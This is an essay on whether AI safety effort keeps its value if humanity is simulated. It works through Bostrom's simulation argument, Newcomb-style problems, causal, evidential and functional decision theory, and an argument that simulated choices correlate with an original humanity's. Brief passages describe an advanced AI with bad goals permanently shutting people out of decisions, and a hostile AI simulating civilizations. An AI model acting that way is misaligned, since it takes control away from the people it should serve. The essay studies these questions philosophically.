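# Does AI safety work keep its value if we are simulated? The argument from correlated choices

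## The simulation argument, AI safety and three theories of choice

An ancestor simulation is a detailed computer simulation of an earlier stage of a civilization, containing conscious people who do not know that they are simulated. Several philosophers think there is a real chance that we live in one. If we do, the people whose choices settle the long-term future belong to an original humanity outside any simulation, which faces or once faced the same choices about artificial intelligence (AI) as we do. Safety effort (work, money or restraint meant to make advanced AI less likely to go disastrously wrong) would then seem to achieve very little here.

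The argument from correlated choices is a reply to this worry. The idea is that people in a faithful enough simulation choose as the original people chose, so when we decide to work on safety, we also decide, in some sense, for the original people. Working out what that sense could be is a task for decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether a person should weigh only what her choice causes or also what it reveals about choices she cannot affect.

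### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) starts from a prediction about computing power. A civilization that has acquired most of the technology physics permits, a stage Bostrom calls "posthuman", could turn whole planets into computers. By one rough estimate, a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 operations a second. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, assuming 100 billion people, 50 years of life each, and between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second for a brain. (Those factors multiply out to more than ten times as much, but this doesn't affect the argument.) One such computer could therefore run all of human history in a tiny fraction of a second. Simulating the surroundings would add little computation, because the simulators need only supply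 what the people inside would notice. They could leave out the interior of the Earth and include only a rough version of the distant stars.

All this assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Bostrom assumes only a modest version of this, that copying the structure of a brain's processing in fine detail, perhaps down to single synapses, would also produce the brain's experiences.

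The rest is counting. Let S be the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to become posthuman, I the fraction of posthuman civilizations with an interest in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that an interested civilization runs. The fraction F of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

F = (S × I × N) / (S × I × N + 1)

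The 1 in the denominator stands for the single unsimulated history that each civilization has. Suppose there are 100 civilizations. Ten survive, one of those ten takes an interest, and it runs 1,000 simulations of a history like ours. There are now 1,000 simulated histories beside 100 real ones, so F is 1,000/1,100, or about 91 percent. The formula gives the same answer: 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 is 10, and 10/11 is 0.91. If only one posthuman civilization in ten thousand took an interest, F would drop to about 1 percent. But the estimates of computing power suggest an N far above 1,000, and with a billion simulations per interested civilization F climbs back to 99.99 percent. When N is that large, only a minute value of S or of I can keep F low. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

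1. Almost no civilization at our level survives to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilization runs a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom adds a principle of indifference to get from a fraction of people to a credence (a degree of belief) about oneself. If a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing in your own experience bears on whether you are one of them, your credence that you are simulated should be x. Bostrom compares this to a gene sequence that x percent of the population carry and that has no visible effects. Without a test, you should be x percent confident that you carry it.

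Critics dispute this step, arguing that a person who starts from the particular things she sees already knows which observer she is, unless some simulated person sees exactly the same things. The philosopher Teruji Thomas also cautions, according to Riley Harris's *Summary: Simulation expectation*, that the argument can be no stronger than our belief that simulated people outnumber the rest.

David Chalmers, whose book *Reality+* (2022) did much to revive the subject, broadly accepts the argument but refines its conclusion. His *Online Appendices for Reality+* uses the term "sim blocker" for anything that would keep simulated people from outnumbering unsimulated people. Bostrom gives two, early extinction and a lack of interest in running simulations. Chalmers adds several more, including that simulated people cannot be conscious, that simulating them takes too much computing power, and that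 simulators take care not to create conscious ones. On this version, the argument supports high confidence that either there is a sim blocker or we are simulated.

Estimates of how likely we are to be simulated vary widely. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to spread one's credence "roughly evenly" over the three alternatives, which puts about a third on our being simulated. Harris, in *The simulation argument reconsidered*, cites a figure of about 20 percent from a 2005 paper by Bostrom. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom writes of a "substantial probability" but declines to give a number, partly because a number would look more precise than it is. Schwitzgebel, in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, quotes Chalmers's figure of "at least 25 percent or so" from *Reality+*, but himself puts the chance at 0.1 to 1 percent.

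Others think the chance is lower. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, does not take the hypothesis seriously as a view of our actual situation, and remarks that 25 percent is "a big number", surely big enough to bear on practical decisions. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that someone who gives only a 10 percent chance to conscious simulated people being possible, and an independent 10 percent chance to anyone making them in large numbers, is still left with 1 percent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a reason to go even lower. Rationality seems to demand negligible credence in scenarios where one's experiences are radically deceptive, and a simulation looks like such a scenario. Schwarz calls this reasoning "a little too quick", since Chalmers has argued that people in a simulation need not be wrong about their tables and trees.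 None of these numbers is based on measurement. But the question about safety effort requires only that the chance be too large to ignore, and Schwitzgebel, who puts it at under 1 percent, agrees with Chalmers that it is.

### Why the choice about AI seems so large

Much of the case for safety effort rests on the size of the future. If engineers build machines that outdo people at nearly every task, including designing better machines, those machines, or whoever controls them, may come to hold most of the power over what happens on Earth and over whatever Earth's descendants reach in space. A system with that much power and bad goals could shut people out of the decision permanently, with nobody able to correct the mistake, while one with good goals could protect an equally long future. On this view, everything later depends on the years in which people first build such systems.

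Brian Tomasik, in Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), uses Bostrom's estimate that around 10^52 people could live if humanity survives the coming centuries. If that is even roughly right, the tens of billions of people who live through those centuries have disproportionate influence, and a tiny reduction in the risk of disaster is worth more than almost anything else they could do. Still, Bostrom regards extinction as a risk that we have to take, according to Christian in *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. A civilization can also lose a great future by never building the technology that would bring it about.

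All of this reasoning takes for granted that the people at the bottleneck are we ourselves, and that the space beyond it is real.

### Why safety effort in a simulation may seem pointless

Suppose instead that we are a simulated humanity, a civilization like the original one but running on a computer somebody else built. Our simulation may well end before the future that safety work is meant to protect. When simulated people build a powerful computer, the simulators have to do its computing for it. Tomasik points out that emulating a planet-sized computer would probably take at least a planet-sized computer, and that the resources for one long simulation could run a great many short ones. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that if simulating even one posthuman civilization takes too many resources, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman. The 2025 FAQ also allows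 for gentler outcomes, in which simulators limit a civilization's computing, or end the civilization without necessarily ending the individuals in it. In any of these cases, most civilizations would be simulated ones that never run genuine simulations of their own. The demand for computing is likely to become too great around the arrival of advanced AI, since that is the technology that would lead people to build such computers.

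The simulation might also continue, but with an AI that controls very little. On Bostrom's picture of how a simulator would save computing power, the galaxies such an AI would set out to settle are compressed images with no matter behind them. The AI could do only what its simulators gave it the computing power to do there. The 10^52 people, and the AI that decides what becomes of them, would belong to the original humanity's future.

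Pablo Stafforini's *The simulation argument and human extinction*, posted on the utilitarian forum Felicifia on 13 May 2013, is an early statement of the worry. It considers Bostrom's alternatives one at a time. If almost every civilization dies out early, ours is doomed anyway, and preventing one cause of extinction delays the end only briefly. If we are simulated, the simulators will plausibly restart the program soon after we kill ourselves. Extinction is about as bad as utilitarians had supposed only if posthumans run no ancestor simulations.

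Aron Vallinder replied eleven days later that the damage is smaller than it sounds. If each alternative gets a credence of one third, reducing the risk of extinction keeps a third of its earlier value, and a third of an astronomical value is still far more than the value of most other causes. That is correct, but it depends on keeping a substantial credence that ours is the original history. A person who came to believe that simulated histories outnumber original ones a billion to one, and that ours is a typical history, would have to divide the earlier value by close to a billion. Tomasik has tried to calculate how much value remains after a division like that, and found that the far future still outweighs the near term by several orders of magnitude.

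The classic form of the pessimistic conclusion predates both posts. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, a response to an early draft of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) advised anyone who might be simulated to "care less about others, live more for today", other things being equal. The argument uses ordinary expected value, in which your decisions should rest on a weighted average over the worlds you might inhabit. If your acts have different consequences in a simulated world, and you care about those consequences, the chance of being simulated should affect your decisions in proportion to its size.

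To show how, Hanson imagines a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, built so that one guest from the future can attend. It lasts a single night and contains little beyond the building. A simulated guest who knew this would have no reason to save for retirement or send money to the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation will end before she retires and does not include Ethiopia. We know nothing so specific about our own world, but if few simulations last through the whole of human history, our world is more likely to end soon than it would otherwise be, and the future deserves less of our attention. If simulators also fill in distant crowds with programs that need little computing power and only behave like people, the welfare of strangers deserves less attention too.

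Hanson's advice mostly counts against AI safety work, because safety effort is mostly a sacrifice now for people who come later, the kind of sacrifice his reasoning discounts most. But Hanson also recommends making one's world look as if it will turn out rich, since simulators may prefer worlds that resemble their own past, which led to rich and powerful descendants. This gives some support to safety work, because a world visibly heading for an AI disaster does not look as if it will turn out rich.

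Bostrom says in the FAQ that Hanson's considerations may be sound but are weak, and that others partly outweigh them. He contends that, to a first approximation, we should do the same things in a simulation as outside one, such as brushing our teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals. This answer is convincing for these examples because their benefits lie mostly in the near term and inside our own world. It is less reassuring about safety work, whose main benefit was supposed to lie in the far future. Bostrom adds that simulation may matter for how we go about creating superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

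Hanson's paper assumes, as most people do, that what counts in favour of an act is what the act brings about. Hanson tells people who care about influencing the unsimulated world that this is harder than it seems, because they can only do it through whoever is watching the simulation. In the discussion under Stafforini's post, on 17 June 2013, Tomasik noted that not everybody has to accept Hanson's assumption. Someone had suggested that we might discourage ancestor simulations to make it less likely that we are in one. Tomasik thought this made no sense for a causal decision theorist but was reasonable for an evidential one. The difference is easiest to see in two invented problems, which have simple numbers and do not require us to settle how simulations work.

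### Newcomb's problem and the exact copy

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which a woman may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in box B if the prediction was that she would take only that box, or left it empty if the prediction was that she would take both. The predictor has gone, and the contents will not change.

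The other problem is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. A copy here means any being, simulated or not, whose decision process gives the same choice as yours in your situation. You and your copy sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each of you must cooperate or defect. You both know that you reason in the same way.

| | Your copy cooperates | Your copy defects |
|---|---|---|
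| **You cooperate** | $1,000,000 each | you get nothing, your copy $1,001,000 |
| **You defect** | you get $1,001,000, your copy nothing | $1,000 each |

In both problems the dollars stand for whatever the person values, and each person cares only about her own. The simulation case is similar. The person cannot affect the copy in the other room, just as we could not affect the original humanity if we were simulated, but it is no coincidence when the two choices agree.

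In the main theories of rational choice, you choose the act with the highest expected value. You calculate an act's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability if you perform the act, then adding up the products. The theories differ in what "if" means in this calculation.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Your act changes the probabilities only of things it could bring about. Say the probability that box B is full is p. The woman's choice cannot alter p, since the predictor has left, so taking box B alone is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. She therefore takes both. The same arithmetic applies to the dilemma with the copy. If q is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × q and defecting is again worth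 $1,000 more. You defect, your copy reasons the same way and defects too, and you each leave with $1,000 when you could each have had a million. Defenders of CDT reply that these set-ups reward irrational people, and that a rational person is not at fault for doing badly in them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor pays people who take one box, whatever their reasons. Hanson's advice considers consequences causally throughout.

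Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news, given everything it is evidence for. EDT reads "if" as "on learning that". On learning that she took only box B, the woman should be 99 percent confident that it contains the million, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. On learning that she took both, she should expect $1,001,000 with a chance of 1 percent and $1,000 with a chance of 99 percent, which comes to $11,000. She therefore takes one box. The gap is larger in the case of the copy, because your choice is almost conclusive evidence of the copy's choice. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. A well-known difficulty for EDT is that it treats all evidence alike. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Smoking would then be bad news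 about your arteries, and on the standard reading of EDT you should give it up, although doing so would not lower your risk of cancer. Some philosophers have proposed refinements under which an evidential decision theorist would smoke, but the same refinements lead her to take both of Newcomb's boxes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed functional decision theory (FDT) to take one box in Newcomb's problem and also to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Under FDT, you choose as if you were settling what your decision procedure outputs wherever it is run. They compare this to two calculators. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, though neither affects the other, because both compute the same sum. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has a model of the woman's reasoning, which is somewhat like a second calculator. When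 she imagines her reasoning ending in "one box", she therefore imagines the prediction changing with it, and gets the same expected payoffs as under EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. Facing her copy, she asks how the reasoning they both follow should end, and cooperates. The lesion computes nothing about her decision, so she holds the chance of cancer fixed and smokes.

This sorting of cases is the attraction of FDT, and also its weak point. It requires a way to tell which things depend on a procedure's output and how they would differ if that output changed. But a fixed procedure given a fixed input can have only one output, so imagining another is a little like imagining that 6288 + 1048 came to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no general method, and call working out such dependencies from observation perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The difficulty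 hardly shows in the stories, because we are told that the copy is exact or that the predictor is right 99 times in 100. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the dependence to weaken, without vanishing, when a model is imperfect or the person it represents is not fully deterministic. A simulated humanity and its original would be a less tidy case of this kind, because there are billions of people on each side and we are not told how alike they are.

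## The argument from correlated choices, premise by premise

*When Simulated Worlds Meet Real Concerns*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, raises the question of what safety research could control if our choices are computations in someone else's system. Its answer is that our efforts may matter "in ways we don't fully understand". The argument from correlated choices is more definite. Two choices are correlated when learning one changes the probability of the other, whether or not either causes the other. The argument has five premises:

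1. An original humanity faces, or once faced, our choice about AI.
2. Its choice is correlated with ours.
3. A rational chooser counts what follows from a choice through correlation as well as through causation.
4. The original humanity's choice affects an enormous future.
5. We care about that future, although it is not ours.

The conclusion is that safety effort keeps its value even if we are simulated. Most people who have made this argument did so in a few sentences of a forum post or comment and left some premises unstated.

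Premise 1 could be false, even though an ancestor is by definition somebody who existed. The simulations in Bostrom's argument include variations on a civilization's history as well as the history itself, and a variation might contain a choice that the real ancestors never faced. Simulators could also invent a civilization outright. *Our Reality*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that we are probably in a simulation run by a powerful AI that wants to know what rival AIs it may meet in space, and so studies what species like ours tend to build. One commenter pointed out that such an AI would also simulate merely possible worlds, in which case the commenter might have no counterpart outside the simulation. The argument could perhaps still work with an alien civilization in place of the original humanity, but our choice would then have to be correlated with the aliens' choice, which is harder to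 believe.

Premise 2 is a factual claim whose truth depends on how closely the simulators have reproduced the people they simulate. Premise 3 is a principle of rationality. It holds in full under evidential decision theory and fails under causal decision theory. Under functional decision theory, it holds only for logical correlation, which exists because two choices are outputs of the same or a similar computation.

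The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has defended the intuition behind premise 3 with a version of the dilemma in which you play against an exact copy of yourself. According to 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, he thinks you should clearly cooperate, contrary to the dominant theory of rational choice. But extending the same idea to other cases implies that it could be sensible to act in the hope of improving universes you can never interact with, or even the past. 80,000 Hours calls this "nuts by anyone's lights", including Carlsmith's.

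The argument about AI safety requires this extension. If our simulators are descendants of the original humanity, the original choice lies in their past, and we would be working on safety partly because doing so is evidence of what the original humanity chose long ago. Many people who would cooperate with a twin in the next room will not want to go this far. But it is hard to say why the order of events should matter, since we cannot causally affect the twin or Newcomb's predictor either.

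Premise 4 is the usual argument for safety effort, applied to the original humanity. Someone who doubts that the arrival of AI decides the fate of 10^52 people has a reason to value safety effort less, but that reason applies whether or not she is simulated.

Premise 5 is easy to overlook because the standard puzzles do not need anything like it. In the dilemma with the copy, you benefit from the copy's cooperation, but we get nothing from the original humanity's good future. We have a reason to want that future only if we care about people we will never meet, in a world that runs ours as a program. Caring about them is a small step for someone who already works on safety for the sake of people a million years from now. It is a larger step for a parent who works on safety so that her children will be alive in thirty years, since they are in the simulation with her.

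On a strong reading of the conclusion, safety effort keeps all its value, and a simulated humanity should value it exactly as much as the original humanity should. This requires that an original certainly exists, that its choice always matches ours, and that we care about its future as much as we would about our own. On a weak reading, safety effort keeps some of its value, possibly a small part. This can hold even if the match is imperfect and our concern is divided. It still requires premise 3, because the strength of the correlation doesn't matter to someone who gives correlation no weight.

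### From a mailing list to LessWrong

The computer engineer Wei Dai worked out an early form of the idea on an internet mailing list, without reference to AI. Dai (2002) imagined two copies of one person, A and B, who must each pick option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. If A picks option 1, the person wins a good television; if A picks option 2, a slightly worse one. If B picks option 1, the person wins a stereo; if B picks option 2, the good television. The person prefers either television to the stereo, but would rather own a television and a stereo than two televisions.

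A copy who thinks of herself as either A or B, with even odds, and looks only at her own prize will pick option 2, since she prefers the worse television to the stereo. Both copies then pick option 2, and the person ends up with two televisions. Dai had at first proposed that each copy should consider herself to be both A and B at once. The copies would then see that they are choosing a pair of prizes, and pick option 1.

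Dai soon found that the proposal does not work in general. In a game Dai called the Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners have forgotten who they are. If both cooperate, they serve one year each, and if both defect, they serve five. If only one defects, the defector serves three months and the other prisoner serves ten years. A prisoner who considers herself to be both prisoners will cooperate. Dai thought this was plainly wrong, because she will serve only one of the two sentences, and she gets a shorter sentence by defecting whatever she expects the other prisoner to do.

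An evidential decision theorist would dispute that verdict if the prisoners reason alike, because Dai's calculation holds the other prisoner's choice fixed. But the games still differ, because A and B both want a good pair of prizes for one person, while the prisoners don't share a goal. A simulated humanity that cares about the original's future is in the same position as A and B. One that cares only about its own world has less in common with its original than the prisoners have with each other, since each prisoner at least gains when the other cooperates.

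In another message to the list, Dai restricted the claim accordingly. An observer moment is the experience of one observer at one time. A person who does not know which of several observer moments she is at can think of herself as being at one of them or at all of them. As long as the people at those moments have no conflict of interest, both ways of thinking can lead to the same decision. Dai's example has two equally plausible theories of physics. In one there is a single copy of you, and in the other there are a trillion, each of whom would have to pay a dollar for an experiment to settle which theory is true. For the two ways of thinking to agree, your probability of being the single copy has to depend on how bad you think it is for a trillion copies to lose a dollar each. If that is a trillion times as bad as one person losing a dollar, the probability is about one in a trillion. If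 it is no worse, the probability is one half. Dai concluded that such a probability is partly a value judgement.

By 2010 Dai had gone further, arguing on LessWrong that people should not use probabilities for this kind of uncertainty at all. For Bostrom's argument, the advice was to consider yourself to be all your copies, both the simulated ones and the one living in an unsimulated 2010, and to decide for all of them together. If you think the unsimulated copy's decisions have by far the most important consequences, you can act mostly as if it were the only one. Dai said this depends on a person's preferences, and has since come to give influence through simulated copies about as much weight as influence through the unsimulated one.

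A commenter on *Our Reality* defends a related position. The commenter argues that all the instances of a mind within one world jointly shape that world, so someone deciding what to do should ask how probable each possible world is rather than which instance she is.

Dai's advice drew two objections from other LessWrong users. One user suspected a version of Pascal's wager, in which we believe that we are unsimulated because the belief benefits us only if it is true. This seems to confuse a belief with a policy, since a person can follow Dai's advice while accepting that nearly all her copies are simulated. Dai replied that the original's decision interacts with those of the simulations, because the simulations might never exist if the original decides wrongly. Dai compared this to a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who cannot tell two motorway exits apart and reaches the second only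 by driving past the first. The comparison fits simulations that a successful humanity runs of its own past, but not those in *Our Reality*, which a hostile AI could keep running long after the original humanity had made the wrong decision.

The other objection is harder to answer. Suppose that a machine will reveal at midnight tomorrow whether you are simulated, and that a second machine, if you switch it on, will then give you pleasure if you are simulated and pain if you are not. Deciding for all your copies together does not tell you whether to switch it on. You still have to weigh the pleasure of the simulated copies against the pain of the unsimulated one, and it is unclear how to do that without something very like a probability. Dai's advice avoids this problem for AI safety only because nearly all the consequences of that work are supposed to occur in the unsimulated world.

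A contributor to Felicifia, the forum where Stafforini had set out the worry about extinction, reached the weak reading through timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory. The contributor argued that, on this theory, our choices in a simulation can still matter a great deal if they correspond to choices the same brains made in the "basement", the unsimulated universe at the bottom of any stack of simulations. But the contributor thought an exact replica of the basement would take too much computing power, and therefore lowered the estimate of how much a simulated mind can influence.

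A commenter under *Our Reality* gives the clearest argument for the strong reading, based on the simulators' motives. Many parties would want to know what happens to civilizations on the verge of advanced AI, so there are probably far more simulated minds that seem to hold enormous influence than minds that really hold it. According to this commenter, we would be simulated only because our decisions are correlated in some important way with decisions that do control huge resources, "otherwise no one would bother running the simulation". The commenter concludes that we might as well act as we would want to if those resources depended on us.

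The argument is ingenious because it derives both the correlation and the high stakes from the fact that somebody chose to simulate us. But it doesn't establish the strong reading. A simulator might run the program for entertainment. Even one who wants to predict real decisions may be content with a model that is right somewhat more often than chance, or one that gives good averages over thousands of runs but is a poor guide to any single civilization. The commenter's practical advice holds up better than the reasoning about value, because we should still do safety work if it kept only a hundredth of its value and nothing else competed for our time.

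### A test case: certainly simulated

Someone who only suspects that she is simulated has another reason to work on safety, because she may be the original, with far more at stake. That reason doesn't depend on correlation, and its presence makes it hard to tell how much the correlation adds. The following case removes that other reason.

Suppose you learn for certain that you are simulated, and that an original faced the same choice you face about whether to put in some safety effort. In the original's world, the effort is worth 5,000 units of whatever makes a future good. In yours, it takes some of your time and money but achieves nothing, because the simulation will end before anybody builds advanced AI. Should you make the effort anyway?

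The description of the case guarantees premises 1 and 4, since there is an original and its choice has large effects. The answer depends on the other three. Let *a* be the probability that the original makes the effort if you do, *b* the probability that the original makes it if you do not, and *w* the weight you give to the original's future, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for full concern. Leaving aside the cost to you, the value of your effort is

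(*a* − *b*) × *w* × 5,000

If the copy is exact and a chooser who counts correlation gives the original's future full weight, then *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. Her effort is worth all 5,000 units, as the strong reading requires. If the resemblance is looser, with *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.6, her effort is worth 1,000. If she also gives the original's future only half weight, it is worth 500, which is still a version of the weak reading.

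Now suppose there is no correlation, because the simulators have changed your character so much that your choice is no evidence of the original's. The original makes the effort with a probability of 0.9 whatever you do. If you make the effort, the original probably does too, but *a* and *b* are equal, so your effort is worth nothing. Premise 2 therefore requires that the original be less likely to make the effort if you don't, not just that simulated and original people usually act alike.

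Suppose instead that you are an exact copy but a causal decision theorist, who rejects premise 3. You can accept that making the effort would be excellent news about the original. But you take *a* and *b* to be the probabilities that your act would bring about, and nothing you do can affect the original's world, so they are again equal. The difference is zero however perfect the match and however much you care.

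Finally, suppose that you count correlation and have a perfect match, but care only about what happens inside your own simulation. Then *w* is 0. Your effort still indicates that a vast future elsewhere has gone better, but that gives you no reason to make the effort. The commenter who defends the strong reading likewise concedes that people who care only about their own short-term experiences can simply enjoy themselves, whether or not they are simulated.

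## Whether a simulated humanity would choose as the original did

In the test case, we assumed that an original exists and that its choice follows yours to a stated degree. In a real simulation, both would depend on what the simulators know about the people they are simulating and what they hope to find out.

### Degrees of likeness

The closest simulation of a person is an exact copy that receives the same inputs. If brains are deterministic, two identical brains that receive the same signals will make the same decisions. If chance affects how neurons fire, the simulators also have to reproduce those chance events in the original's brain to guarantee the same decisions.

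In Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a copy need only share your current sensory inputs and your behaviour for some length of time, possibly a short one, so its distant surroundings can differ from yours. An afternoon would be enough to decide whether to apply for a job in AI safety. But a career in safety takes thousands of decisions over decades, and an exact copy would have to keep hearing the same news and meeting the same colleagues throughout. The simulators could hardly arrange this without simulating the colleagues too. Tomasik similarly argues that friends and acquaintances are hard to fake and that their behaviour depends on other people in turn. He guesses that most simulations that need high accuracy contain everyone alive on Earth at the time.

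Two agents can also be alike in a looser sense, by running the same decision process on slightly different inputs. The forum post *notes on can you control the past* points out that rational cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires only that the other player run your decision algorithm, which is "notably smaller than your entire mind". Two people who share that algorithm might draw quite different pictures and still both cooperate. Tomasik likewise expects a brain to make the same decisions despite small changes, such as whether one random neuron fires.

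For two choices about safety effort to match in this way, the inputs that the decision depends on have to match. Suppose a programmer will move into safety work if she thinks the chance of an AI disaster is above 10 percent. If she puts the chance at 40 percent, her simulated counterpart will still move even if she has read different articles and made different friends. If she puts it at 10.5 percent, a single reassuring conversation could keep her counterpart from moving. This is a difficulty for the argument from correlated choices, because the argument is most useful in practice to undecided people, whose choices simulators would find hardest to reproduce.

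People with different lives can still make the same decision if the question they face is narrow enough. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene imagines a computer scientist called Margaret who writes a program to run millions of simulations of her own past, with different starting conditions and chance events. The program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret chooses to create simulations of her own. The Margarets have different pasts, but those who finish writing the program all face the same question and the same risk, and if they reason carefully, many of them will probably answer it alike. The decision to work on AI safety is much less narrow, because it also involves salaries, families and where the jobs are.

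Knowing that you are simulated directly affects the choice. In the test case you learned this for certain, and your original presumably did not. If the knowledge leads you to give up on safety work, your decision is poor evidence of what an original without it would do. The correlation is more reliable between people who only suspect that they are simulated, because people outside simulations can suspect it too. A commenter under *Our Reality* makes this point about whole civilizations. Unsimulated people on the verge of advanced AI are in much the same position as we are, and many of the influential ones may believe, reasonably but wrongly, that they are simulated. That belief could change the AI they build, so simulators would want to reproduce it.

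The next case is a simulated person whose reasoning is only similar to the original's. Suppose the simulators know from surviving records that a woman of a certain age wrote software for a certain AI company, and invent everything else about her. Her choice will match the original's only if the two women find the same considerations persuasive and give them similar weight. Learning what one of them chose might make you a few percentage points more confident about what the other chose. Functional decision theory counts only the part of that increase that comes from reasoning the two women share.

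The least similar case is a civilization that resembles ours only in outline. It might have rival companies, frightened governments, and people who are both cautious and ambitious, but no copy of you. Its choice could match ours only if its incentives and institutions were like ours, and that choice would have to be a collective one, such as whether to slow down before building a superintelligence.

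### One person's choice and everybody's

About the same number of people could go into safety work in the original world and the simulation even if individual choices don't match. If a million people in each world independently have a 1 percent chance of going into safety work, about 10,000 will do so in each, and the two totals will seldom differ by more than 300. Yet one person's choice is no evidence about her counterpart's. So even if simulated civilizations reliably put about as much work into safety as real ones, this would not establish the second premise of the argument, that our choice is correlated with the original's.

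The reverse can also happen: simulated people can almost always choose as their originals did and still reach a different collective decision. Suppose that a legislature with 100 members votes on an AI safety law, which needs 51 votes to pass, and that each simulated member has a 98 percent chance of voting as her original did, independently of the others. If the original vote was 70 to 30, the simulated law will almost certainly pass as well. If it was 51 to 49, the simulated law will pass only about 65 percent of the time, because two members switch sides on average and a net loss of one vote is enough to defeat the law.

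For a member deciding how to vote, however, a close result makes the choice more important. Her counterpart still votes as she does 98 percent of the time, and that vote matters far more at 51 to 49 than at 70 to 30. She can't infer from the law's success in her world that it succeeded in the original, but the case for an individual's safety effort doesn't depend on that inference.

Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?*, an interview with Bostrom, lists questions he would like to answer by rerunning human history many times, including how accidental its large patterns are and whether almost every rerun would produce the same basic technologies. If the large patterns are nearly inevitable, a simulated humanity will make the same combined choice about AI as the original, but a few more people working on safety will probably not change that choice in either world. If the patterns are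 accidental, a few people could make a great difference, but the two civilizations may well make different choices.

### Why simulators would want realistic decisions

The best reason to expect a simulated humanity to choose as the original did is that many simulators would find such a match useful. Researchers would like to know what would have happened if some event had gone differently, and Greene thinks the "holy grail" for such work would be simulations that obey the laws of nature and let researchers vary the starting conditions. A simulation that departed far from physical law or human psychology would yield nothing useful. Researchers could not, for instance, remove people's desire to build simulations of their own and still expect to learn how people behave. Greene also argues that simulated people would behave as real people do only if the processes that govern them nearly matched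 those of a human mind.

Bostrom's imagined reruns of history would continue a little beyond our own time, to show how often a new technology wipes out a civilization like ours and what the surviving civilizations did to survive. He told Scientific American that a mature civilization could run them on computers, with slightly different starting conditions each time. It might have to simulate every neuron in every brain, but not every molecule, because the goal would be to recreate the general patterns of history rather than one particular run. This is good evidence that simulated people would respond to the dangers of AI much as real people do, but weaker evidence that any of them would be a copy of you, since a researcher studying general patterns doesn't need you in particular.

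A simulation with rough physics could still match the original's choices about AI, because errors at the molecular level will not change anyone's mind about it. In the comments on *Our Reality*, one reader objected that engineers who simulate cars leave out the molecules, so simulating the whole Earth would be a wasteful way to find out what AI people would build. Another replied that only the brains need much detail, while everything else only has to fool them. This commenter guessed that a trillion operations a second, or perhaps a hundred times as many, could capture a brain's decision-making well enough. Even at the higher figure, a planet-sized computer performing Bostrom's 10^42 operations a second could run more than a billion billion populations of eight billion people at once. A third commenter said that a convincing tree needs detail down to tens of microns, about the limit of unaided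 sight, and that the program can add more if somebody uses a microscope.

Computer chips need more careful simulation, because the AI a civilization builds depends on its hardware. But the simulators could make the chips behave approximately as real ones do without modeling the electrons inside them.

The same commenter describes another way the simulators might save computation, which would matter more to us. They might simulate in full only the people who make key decisions about AI, and everyone else in less detail. How closely your choice matched your original's would then depend on who you are. The head of an AI company might be simulated faithfully, and a voter who writes to her representative about AI only roughly. But if very rough simulations of people are not conscious, anyone who is conscious is not one of them.

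All of this assumes that the simulators want knowledge. Simulators who wanted entertainment might prefer a better story to an accurate one. Greene thinks we should start by assuming that entertainment is no more likely a motive than research. He points out that one simulation of the outbreak of World War I could entertain somebody, whereas finding out what caused the war would take a very large number. If so, research simulations could contain most of the simulated people. *Our Reality* adds that our history is badly plotted for entertainment, with storylines that break off and genocides that nobody prevented. It also notes that most of us have dull roles, whereas people who play historical video games usually prefer to be kings. These are weak clues, because we know very little about what an advanced civilization would find entertaining.

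### How a simulated history could go astray

Simulators who want an exact replica of the past may still be unable to make one. The forum contributor who reached the weak reading through timeless decision theory thought they would have to piece the past together from books and recordings, and compared the result to a film about the fall of Julius Caesar in which the costumes and main events are about right and the film-makers have made up the rest. Simulators would have much better records of our time than of Caesar's, including billions of messages and hours of video. But somebody's decision to accept or turn down a job may depend on a private doubt the night before, and that doubt may leave no record.

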